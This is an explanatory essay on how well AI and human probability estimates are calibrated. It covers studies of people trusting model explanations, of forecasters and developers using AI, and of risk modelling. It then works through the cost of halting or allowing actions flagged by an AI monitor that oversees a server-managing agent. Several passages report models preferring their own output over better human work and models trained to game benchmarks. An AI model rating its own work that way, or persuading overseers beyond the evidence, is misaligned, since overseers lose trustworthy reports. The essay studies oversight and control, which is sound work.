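The two forecasting studies provide better evidence because they tested transfer to later events. In Chandak and colleagues' test, the trained model kept its advantage over the original for all four months, although both got worse from month to month. Every question came with news up to a month before its outcome, so the models weren't forecasting further ahead in August than in May. They may have done worse because their knowledge was increasingly out of date or the later questions were harder. Dai and colleagues' test extends about nine months past the training data. Both studies cover fairly ordinary news over less than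 a year.

Calibration can fail suddenly when the conditions that produce the outcomes change. Suppose a model has learned that governments reverse a certain kind of policy in 10% of cases, and forecasts 10% each time. Its expected Brier score is 0.09. If a crisis raises the true rate to 40%, the same forecasts score 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. More training on the old outcomes would only make the model more certain of 10%.

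Unprecedented events have no past outcomes to train on, and a Brier reward provides little incentive to get small probabilities right. A model trained on this reward could learn to forecast elections very well and still misjudge the probability of a rare accident by a factor of ten.

A direct test would use four copies of one model. Researchers would leave the first unchanged, correct the second with Platt scaling, train the third on quizzes, and train the fourth on forecasting outcomes up to a fixed date. All four would then forecast the same future events on the same day, with the same news and no market prices. Judges who hadn't seen the forecasts would sort the events into ordinary ones, familiar kinds under changed conditions (such as elections under a new voting system), and ones with no close precedent.

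The researchers would compare each trained copy with the unchanged one, separately for each kind of question. If Platt scaling helped as much as the longer training, the benefit would probably come from shifting the model's probabilities up or down. If the longer training also improved discrimination on events without close past cases, the model would have learned something more useful than how to shift its probabilities.

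If two copies' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, MacKay's method implies that detecting a difference of 0.01 in their Brier scores would take about 400 questions of each kind, and more if many of the outcomes shared a cause. This is feasible for events with moderate probabilities, but testing forecasts of 1% would take far more questions.

The live test might run for years without a large change in conditions. Researchers could get an answer sooner by using a model trained only on text from before 2020. They could train it on outcomes up to the end of 2019, then check whether it stayed calibrated through the first year of the pandemic.

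## Experiments on people who rely on AI judgement

A calibrated model helps an overseer only if the overseer can tell how confident the model is. Chatbots usually give an answer and an explanation without a probability, so people have to judge from the text how much to trust the answer.

### Reading confidence from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge whether a language model's answer is right. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions. For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to its possible next words, and had the model write an explanation. Then 122 people read 40 questions each, with the answers and explanations, and estimated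 the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

Internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75–78%, depending on the model. The average reader's estimates had an AUROC of 59–60%, not far above the 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore did not give readers much of the information contained in the models' internal confidence.

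Readers were also too confident in the multiple-choice answers, with an expected calibration error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. Part of this error may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so as to cover a wide range of the models' internal confidence, and the two models got only 50–55% of the multiple-choice questions right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on this set even if they judged chatbots well in general. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

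Self-reported knowledge of a topic didn't seem to help readers judge GPT-3.5's answers. Readers who thought they could answer more than half of the questions on a topic had an AUROC of 60%, compared with 58% for other readers, and their calibration was no better.

In a second experiment, 179 people read model answers that were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. Their AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

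Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem. People who rate chatbot answers tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones, so training on those ratings could make explanations more convincing than the answers warrant.

To see whether honest wording would help, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" when that confidence was low. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. This only simulates a system with honest wording, because every reader had also seen explanations whose wording didn't match. People who used such a system for weeks might learn to rely on its wording more, or might stop noticing it.

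Matching the wording did not help people choose better answers. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. Knowing that an answer is doubtful may be more useful at work than in a quiz, because an overseer could still delay a decision or ask for another test.

Honest wording also depends on a good measure of the model's confidence. In a small test by Meyer and colleagues, a model's average confidence was 92% in biographical claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% in claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, but if the gap is usually that small, a model could honestly write "fairly sure" about both kinds.

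Long explanations may persuade people as well as reassure them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems changed people's political views more than champion debaters did, and were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. An overseer who finds a model's safety argument convincing has therefore learned little about whether the argument is correct.

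In one experiment, when the AI was limited to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Asking for brief explanations might protect overseers too, but the experiment was about political opinions, not safety decisions.

### How far people follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time, although it was wrong about half the time. Following the model was sensible, despite looking like automation bias, because most people would have been even less accurate on their own. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

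In other experiments, people gave AI advice moderate weight. *Weight of advice* is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards an adviser's. For example, someone who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 141 has given the advice a weight of 0.41. That was the average weight that forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave to a personal AI assistant, compared with 0.44 for a human expert. Their forecasts became more accurate on average after they received advice.

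When the forecasters saw advice from two AI systems, they gave their own first estimate a weight of only 0.35 and the two systems a combined weight of 0.65. This makes sense if the systems make different mistakes, but if both make the same mistake, as the models in Kaddour and colleagues' test often did, that mistake gets almost two thirds of the weight.

How much people rely on AI also depends on how accurate they think it is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people used AI recommendations to help them estimate the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21. People who thought the AI was ten percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more weight, and those who were ten points more confident in their own estimates gave it about 0.03 less. Both adjustments are in the right direction, but people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy may be wrong when they use it for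 something new.

None of these experiments tested whether people ignore strong evidence against a machine's advice, so they are weak evidence about automation bias. They also didn't test what happens when an adviser moves from a field where it is reliable to one where it isn't. The readers' difficulty in spotting wrong answers suggests that many people would miss such a change, especially if the explanations sounded just as confident as before.

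### Forecasters with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how help from a deliberately poor adviser affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of that year. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to forecast carefully, starting from base rates. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

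| Quantity | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing speed | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

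*Average size of error, in standard deviations of the control group's errors; lower is better.*

Both assistants reduced the average error, by 24% and 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse than the careful assistant's on all six questions. Its figure for migrants was 471% too high, while the careful assistant's was 20% too high.

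The Bitcoin question explains much of this surprising result. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing speed, an enormous number, with the price of a bitcoin. The overconfident assistant led people to give much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced the average error by about 40% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results, but their reason is plausible.

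People with the bad assistant did better than the control group, but the control group also used AI, a weaker assistant that refused to forecast. The results therefore can't show whether people would have done better alone. Even a bad assistant may help by giving a rough figure to someone who has no idea how many commercial flights there are in a day. The questions also asked for quantities instead of probabilities, so the experiment measured accuracy, not calibration.

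The planned analysis found no significant difference between how much the assistants helped on hard and easy questions. The hard questions were those about migrants and Bitcoin, which the control group had rated hardest. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant helped significantly less on hard questions, but the migrant question was then the only hard one. On that question, people with the overconfident assistant did about as well as the control group, while those with the careful one had half the error. One question is far too little evidence to show that bad advice is more harmful on hard problems. The researchers also didn't sort questions by how unfamiliar they were.

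A bad assistant may do more harm to a group's forecast than to an individual's. Without the Bitcoin question, the typical error of the group median was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. Taking a median works well when people's errors partly cancel out, but if everyone consults the same assistant, its errors may affect them all in the same way. When the Bitcoin question is included, however, the overconfident assistant's group was the most accurate, so the greater harm to group forecasts remains uncertain.

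*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a smaller study that used newer models and probabilities. Ming had 78 people work in teams of three on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each person made their own forecasts, and some teams could use one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

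| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |

People with AI scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who asked the model to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their first guess instead of challenging it. Overseers also often form a view first and then ask an AI system whether it agrees.

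The differences between the three groups are much less certain than they appear from the scores. People chose how to use the model, so the best group may have done better because it contained better forecasters. Team members also worked together, and nine people could come from as few as three teams. Ming excluded one person with a negative Brier score, which suggests a mistake in the data because an average of squares cannot be negative. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

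Ming also tried a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. 30% of people reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% for the other models, but users disliked it and rated it 1 or 2 out of 10. Overseers given a tool like this might stop using it.

Other recent experiments also give little reason to expect a person working with a model to beat the model alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models to predict which Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model put nearly four in five pairs of projects in the right order, and teams of people and AI did not improve on it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) tested forecasts of whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Markets that combined people and AI had the lowest errors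 in sociology and political science, but in psychology people did best without AI.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided randomly, with equal odds, whether the programmers could use AI on each task.

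Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but after finishing, they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They were also selective about the AI's output, using fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Someone can be properly sceptical of an AI system's individual outputs and still overestimate how useful it is.

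One likely reason is that a developer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took but not how long it would have taken without AI. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made it feel faster.

Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time needed by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. Because everyone was estimating the same quantity, the trial shows that a consensus about AI's usefulness can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

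The developers' optimism may have become more accurate as the tools improved. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot with those tasks, so METR thinks the true gain is larger, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the gain's size.

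Someone who learned from the first trial to subtract about 40 percentage points from developers' estimates would probably have been too pessimistic by the second trial. Corrections for people's optimism about AI can go out of date, as corrections for economic forecasts can.

A survey by METR (2026) suggests that some people still overestimate their gains. The 349 technical workers surveyed in early 2026 gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, but they could also have overcorrected,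 like the calibration specialists whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested.

### Trust without feedback

Nearly all these experiments used tasks whose answers the researchers already had or would have within weeks. Someone who used AI for such tasks every day could keep a record of how often it was right and adjust their trust, but overseers have no such record for advice about a new kind of harm.

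The staff's own decisions partly determine what they find out. If an AI system rates a release as dangerous and the company cancels it, nobody learns whether the release would have caused an accident. Like METR's developers, the staff see only one of the two outcomes they would need to compare. They may come to believe that the system has prevented several disasters when it has only raised false alarms.

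Most of the participants were also members of the public, with little knowledge of the subject and a few dollars at stake. Safety staff know more about AI and have stronger reasons to be careful, so they may notice errors that these people missed. However, the developers in METR's study were experts in their own projects and still misjudged how much AI was helping them.

When a company releases a system on an AI model's advice, a few years without an accident are weak evidence that the model's low estimates of accident risk were right. The company's staff may still come to trust the model more as a result.

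## Deciding when the stated probabilities are untested

Overseers can get the probabilities for a decision from experts, AI systems or their own judgement. If nobody has tested those probabilities, overseers still have to decide how much weight to give them.

### From test scores to expected harm

AI companies typically choose a threshold of dangerous ability, such as a score on a hacking test, and add safeguards when a model reaches it, rather than estimate the probability of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that these thresholds measure what a model can do instead of the harm that follows, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient.

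They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. For example, 100 groups that each make 10 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, cause an expected $10 million of damage. If AI raised the attempts to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would rise to $22.5 million.

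The figures for attacks without AI come from past cases, threat reports and expert review. To estimate how AI would change one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave figures with confidence ranges, discussed their disagreements and then gave new figures. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when imagining an AI system that could solve harder test problems.

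The AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They published them so that other experts could criticise them.

### Simulated experts

Few people know enough about both AI and a particular kind of harm, and their time is expensive, so Murray and colleagues also asked language models to play the experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each simulated expert gets a detailed professional profile and has to give reasons for its estimates.

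The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their quantities were often much lower, so they estimated a lower total risk. This gap grew as the test problems got harder. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the human experts, especially about more capable AI. The human experts may have been too pessimistic, so we can't tell which group was closer to the truth. Still, narrow ranges are hard to justify for AI systems that nobody has yet seen in use. Small errors in the same direction also multiply, so if an expert sets all four factors 30% too low, the total is 76% too low.

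The researchers ran four checks on the simulated experts. They tested whether the models could predict how long people had taken to solve hacking problems, whether the models' risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the problems AI could solve, and whether those estimates moved in the right direction when an attacker became more skilled or a target better defended. They also compared the trends in the estimates with those from human experts. Only the first check used known outcomes, and those were solving times rather than attacks.

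*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, notes promising results in which simulated experts' estimates correlated highly with human estimates or known answers. But correlation can't establish calibration, because estimates that were all a tenth of the true figures would still correlate perfectly with them. The workshop report recommends putting simulated experts through structured procedures like those used for people. This is sensible, but it doesn't supply the outcomes needed to test calibration.

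### Pricing imagined disasters

Estimates of cyberattacks can at least start from past attacks. For harms without such a record, Carpenter and colleagues propose a method they call "dark speculation", in which writers invent stories of catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate each story's probability and losses. The organisers then add the result to their estimate of total risk, publish the updated estimate and commission another story.

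One of their examples is a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a cheap nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Someone could intervene at several points in this story, such as when the terrorist questions the AI system or looks for a laboratory. Overseers could use the story to choose safeguards even if the underwriters' probability was badly wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters separate, because a vivid story may frighten the people who wrote it. Underwriters who didn't write the story can more easily conclude that the event is very unlikely.

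They also prove that people who don't speculate will underestimate the expected loss. For one kind of event, the shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is the event's yearly frequency, ξ is the average loss, and π is the chance that people would have thought of the event without speculating. If the frequency is 0.1%, the average loss is $10 billion and π is 20%, the shortfall is $8 million a year.

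However, this result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the losses, and separately consider underwriters who are too anxious, but an imagined disaster has no outcome that could reveal either problem. Ignoring a risk underestimates its expected loss by 100%, while a threefold overestimate is 200% too high. By that measure, a price based on an overestimate is better than no price only if the estimate is less than twice the true expected loss.

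Nobody has yet reported a trial of the full process for AI, although the US terrorism insurance programme does something similar. Publishing the stories could show attackers, or an AI system with harmful goals, which plans overseers are prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, but then fewer people could check the estimates. The total still leaves out events that nobody has imagined, and the Good–Turing method gives a usable estimate for these only if the source of incidents is stable.

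### AI systems that rate AI work

AI systems also provide estimates about their own developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models. The share Claude leads matters for safety because AI that does more of the research could speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems.

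There is some reason to doubt such ratings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, with people grading the results. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and in research tasks the models preferred their own output to better human work. If Anthropic's raters have the same bias, they may give Claude too much credit, which would make 26% too high. But judging which piece of work is better isn't the same as judging who led it, so Hong's result doesn't establish whether the 26% is wrong, or by how much.

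People could measure the error, because the work has already happened. Suppose staff who don't know the ratings examine a random sample of the work. They agree with 60% of the ratings that say Claude led, and find that Claude led 5% of the work credited to people. The corrected share would be 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 5%, or about 19%. The increase since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, if similar raters scored both months.

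Hong's tests also show a problem with estimating risk from benchmark scores, as Murray and colleagues do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so a risk model that used only the index would rate them about equally dangerous. But Claude scored 17 points higher on the real tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that companies sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

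An outside assessment can help, but it may be hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The two views are compatible, and METR's wide range conveys the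 uncertainty better than a single figure would.

### A decision that depends on a guess

Suppose an AI monitor checks the actions of an agent that manages a company's servers. Halting an action costs $20, and a failure costs $10,000. Halting is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%. The monitor's estimate is 0.1%, so the expected cost of continuing is $10 and the company should let the action go ahead.

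But the monitor may never have faced an action like this one. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that the case lies outside anything it was tested on, and guess that 2% of such actions fail. The combined risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

The expected cost of continuing is now $29, so the company should halt the action.

The form of this argument comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who studied the safety of particle colliders. If a report concludes that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The actual chance is

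P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Accounting for possible flaws could in principle lower the estimate, but when the stated probability is this low, almost any alternative is higher.

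Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. This is some evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed. A safety analysis of a US collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk was below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

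It is much harder to say how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original. By contrast, when designers of a 1954 nuclear test overlooked a reaction, the explosion was about twice the top of their predicted range. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of the right figure for the Large Hadron Collider.

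Staff at the server company have the same difficulty with their 2%. The table shows the combined risk for other guesses. The company should halt the action if the figure is above 0.2%.

| Chance that the case is unfamiliar | 1% of unfamiliar actions fail | 2% fail | 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.199% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.195% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.29% | 1.09% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 0.48% | 2.08% |

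If there is a 10% chance that the case is unfamiliar, the decision changes when the failure rate for unfamiliar actions exceeds 1.1%. Someone with no experience of such actions can't tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to halt.

A second safeguard would make the guess matter less. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that a flaw in one doesn't undermine the others. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that any tiny black holes would decay. The second was that black holes that didn't decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make the harmless history of natural collisions good evidence of safety. The third was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain stars. In the server example, a limit on the agent's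 permissions might prevent 80% of failures in unfamiliar cases. The failure rate there would fall from 2% to 0.4% and the combined risk to 0.13%, so the action could go ahead. A second copy of the monitor would help less, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

### Whether rough numbers help

People who favour using numbers can point out that the calculation shows exactly what the decision depends on. Two managers who disagree about halting the action may find that they disagree only about the 2%. Murray and colleagues use this argument to support publishing their estimates, because experts can see where they disagree and try to improve the figures. They note that the nuclear and aviation industries moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment for similar reasons.

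*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers have to use rough, disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. It compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

Sceptics worry that a number gives a guess more authority than it deserves. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that a very low probability of disaster isn't robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much higher. It cites Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the Large Hadron Collider's safety case and spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No scientific argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. Similarly, the 0.29% in the server example looks as precise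 as the monitor's 0.1%, although most of it comes from a guess, and people are poor at judging an answer's reliability from its explanation.

Another objection is that small probabilities of enormous losses could justify stopping almost anything. If a failure cost $10 billion instead of $10,000, the threshold for halting would fall to one in 500 million. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who persuades people to hand over their money by promising a vast reward they can't rule out. Ord and colleagues reply that some fears have no plausible mechanism. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't work for new AI systems, because some of the ways they could cause a disaster are plausible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues instead that the claimed probabilities of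 an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are also untested, so a sceptic has little reason to accept this argument.

Numbers help identify which guess a decision depends on, but they are a weak reason to choose one option when a small change in that guess would favour the other. In such cases, staff could report the break-even point instead of a single risk. For example, instead of "the risk is 0.29%", they could write "halt the action if you think more than 1.1% of unfamiliar actions fail". This conveys the same reasoning without implying that anyone knows the failure rate.

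### Acting without a tested probability

One way to avoid relying on the guess is to trust the monitor only on the kinds of action it was tested on, and halt the rest. The table compares this rule's average cost per action with that of always continuing or always halting, still assuming that 10% of actions are unfamiliar. The imperfect check misses 20% of unfamiliar actions and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

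| Rule | 1% of unfamiliar actions fail | 2% fail | 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | $19 | $29 | $109 |
| Always halt | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Halt unfamiliar actions, perfect check | $11 | $11 | $11 |
| Halt unfamiliar actions, imperfect check | $13 | $15 | $31 |

With a perfect check, the failure rate for unfamiliar actions no longer affects the cost, and halting them is right if that rate is above 0.2%. At a 2% failure rate, the company should be willing to pay up to $9 per action for a perfect check. With the imperfect check, the failure rate does affect the cost, and if it is 10%, halting everything is cheaper. Staff also need to decide what counts as familiar, which is the reference class problem again. They can measure how many unfamiliar actions the check misses only if they have examples of such actions.

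The monitor could pass an unfamiliar action to a person without giving a probability, instead of simply halting it. This makes sense if the person can find out more, for example by reading the code or asking the agent's users, but it helps much less if they would also be guessing. The review takes time, and most of the alarms will be false. If the company halts 1,000 actions that each have a 0.29% risk of failure, it prevents about three failures. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one may start approving cases without reading them. To find out which halted actions would have failed, staff would have to run some of them on a copy of the system where failures do no damage.

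Some people would rather give a range than a single guess, and act on the worst figure in it. If the failure rate for unfamiliar actions could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the combined risk is between 0.10% and 1.09%, so a cautious company would halt. The possible losses support this choice, because halting wastes at most $10 and continuing could cost $89 more than halting. However, the top of the range is also a guess. Someone who can't rule out that every unfamiliar action fails would have to halt whenever the chance of an unfamiliar case was above about one in a thousand, and that rule would stop nearly every new product.

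Taking a smaller, reversible step first can be better. Suppose the company tries the action on a twentieth of its servers. The trial costs $5 to set up, and a failure would cost $500. At a risk of 0.29%, the expected cost is $6.45. The company still has to decide about the other servers, and one successful trial is weak evidence about the failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 1,500 independent successes to show that the rate is below 0.2%. Small trials also can't reveal a failure that happens only at full scale, and some steps are impossible to reverse. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't take back copies people have downloaded.

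Overseers can also plan around the trend in AI's abilities instead of relying on anyone's judgement of when a dangerous ability will arrive. Such judgements can be far off. The biosecurity experts expected a model to match top virologists in about 2030, but one already had. Trends can change too, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. A company that expected two years to prepare safeguards, based on the earlier trend, would have had about 13 months. Planning for a faster trend than the current one would give more protection, but the company would pay for some safeguards long before it needed them. Even a correct trend would only help to predict when a model could do something dangerous, so staff would still need another way to estimate how likely the model was to cause harm.
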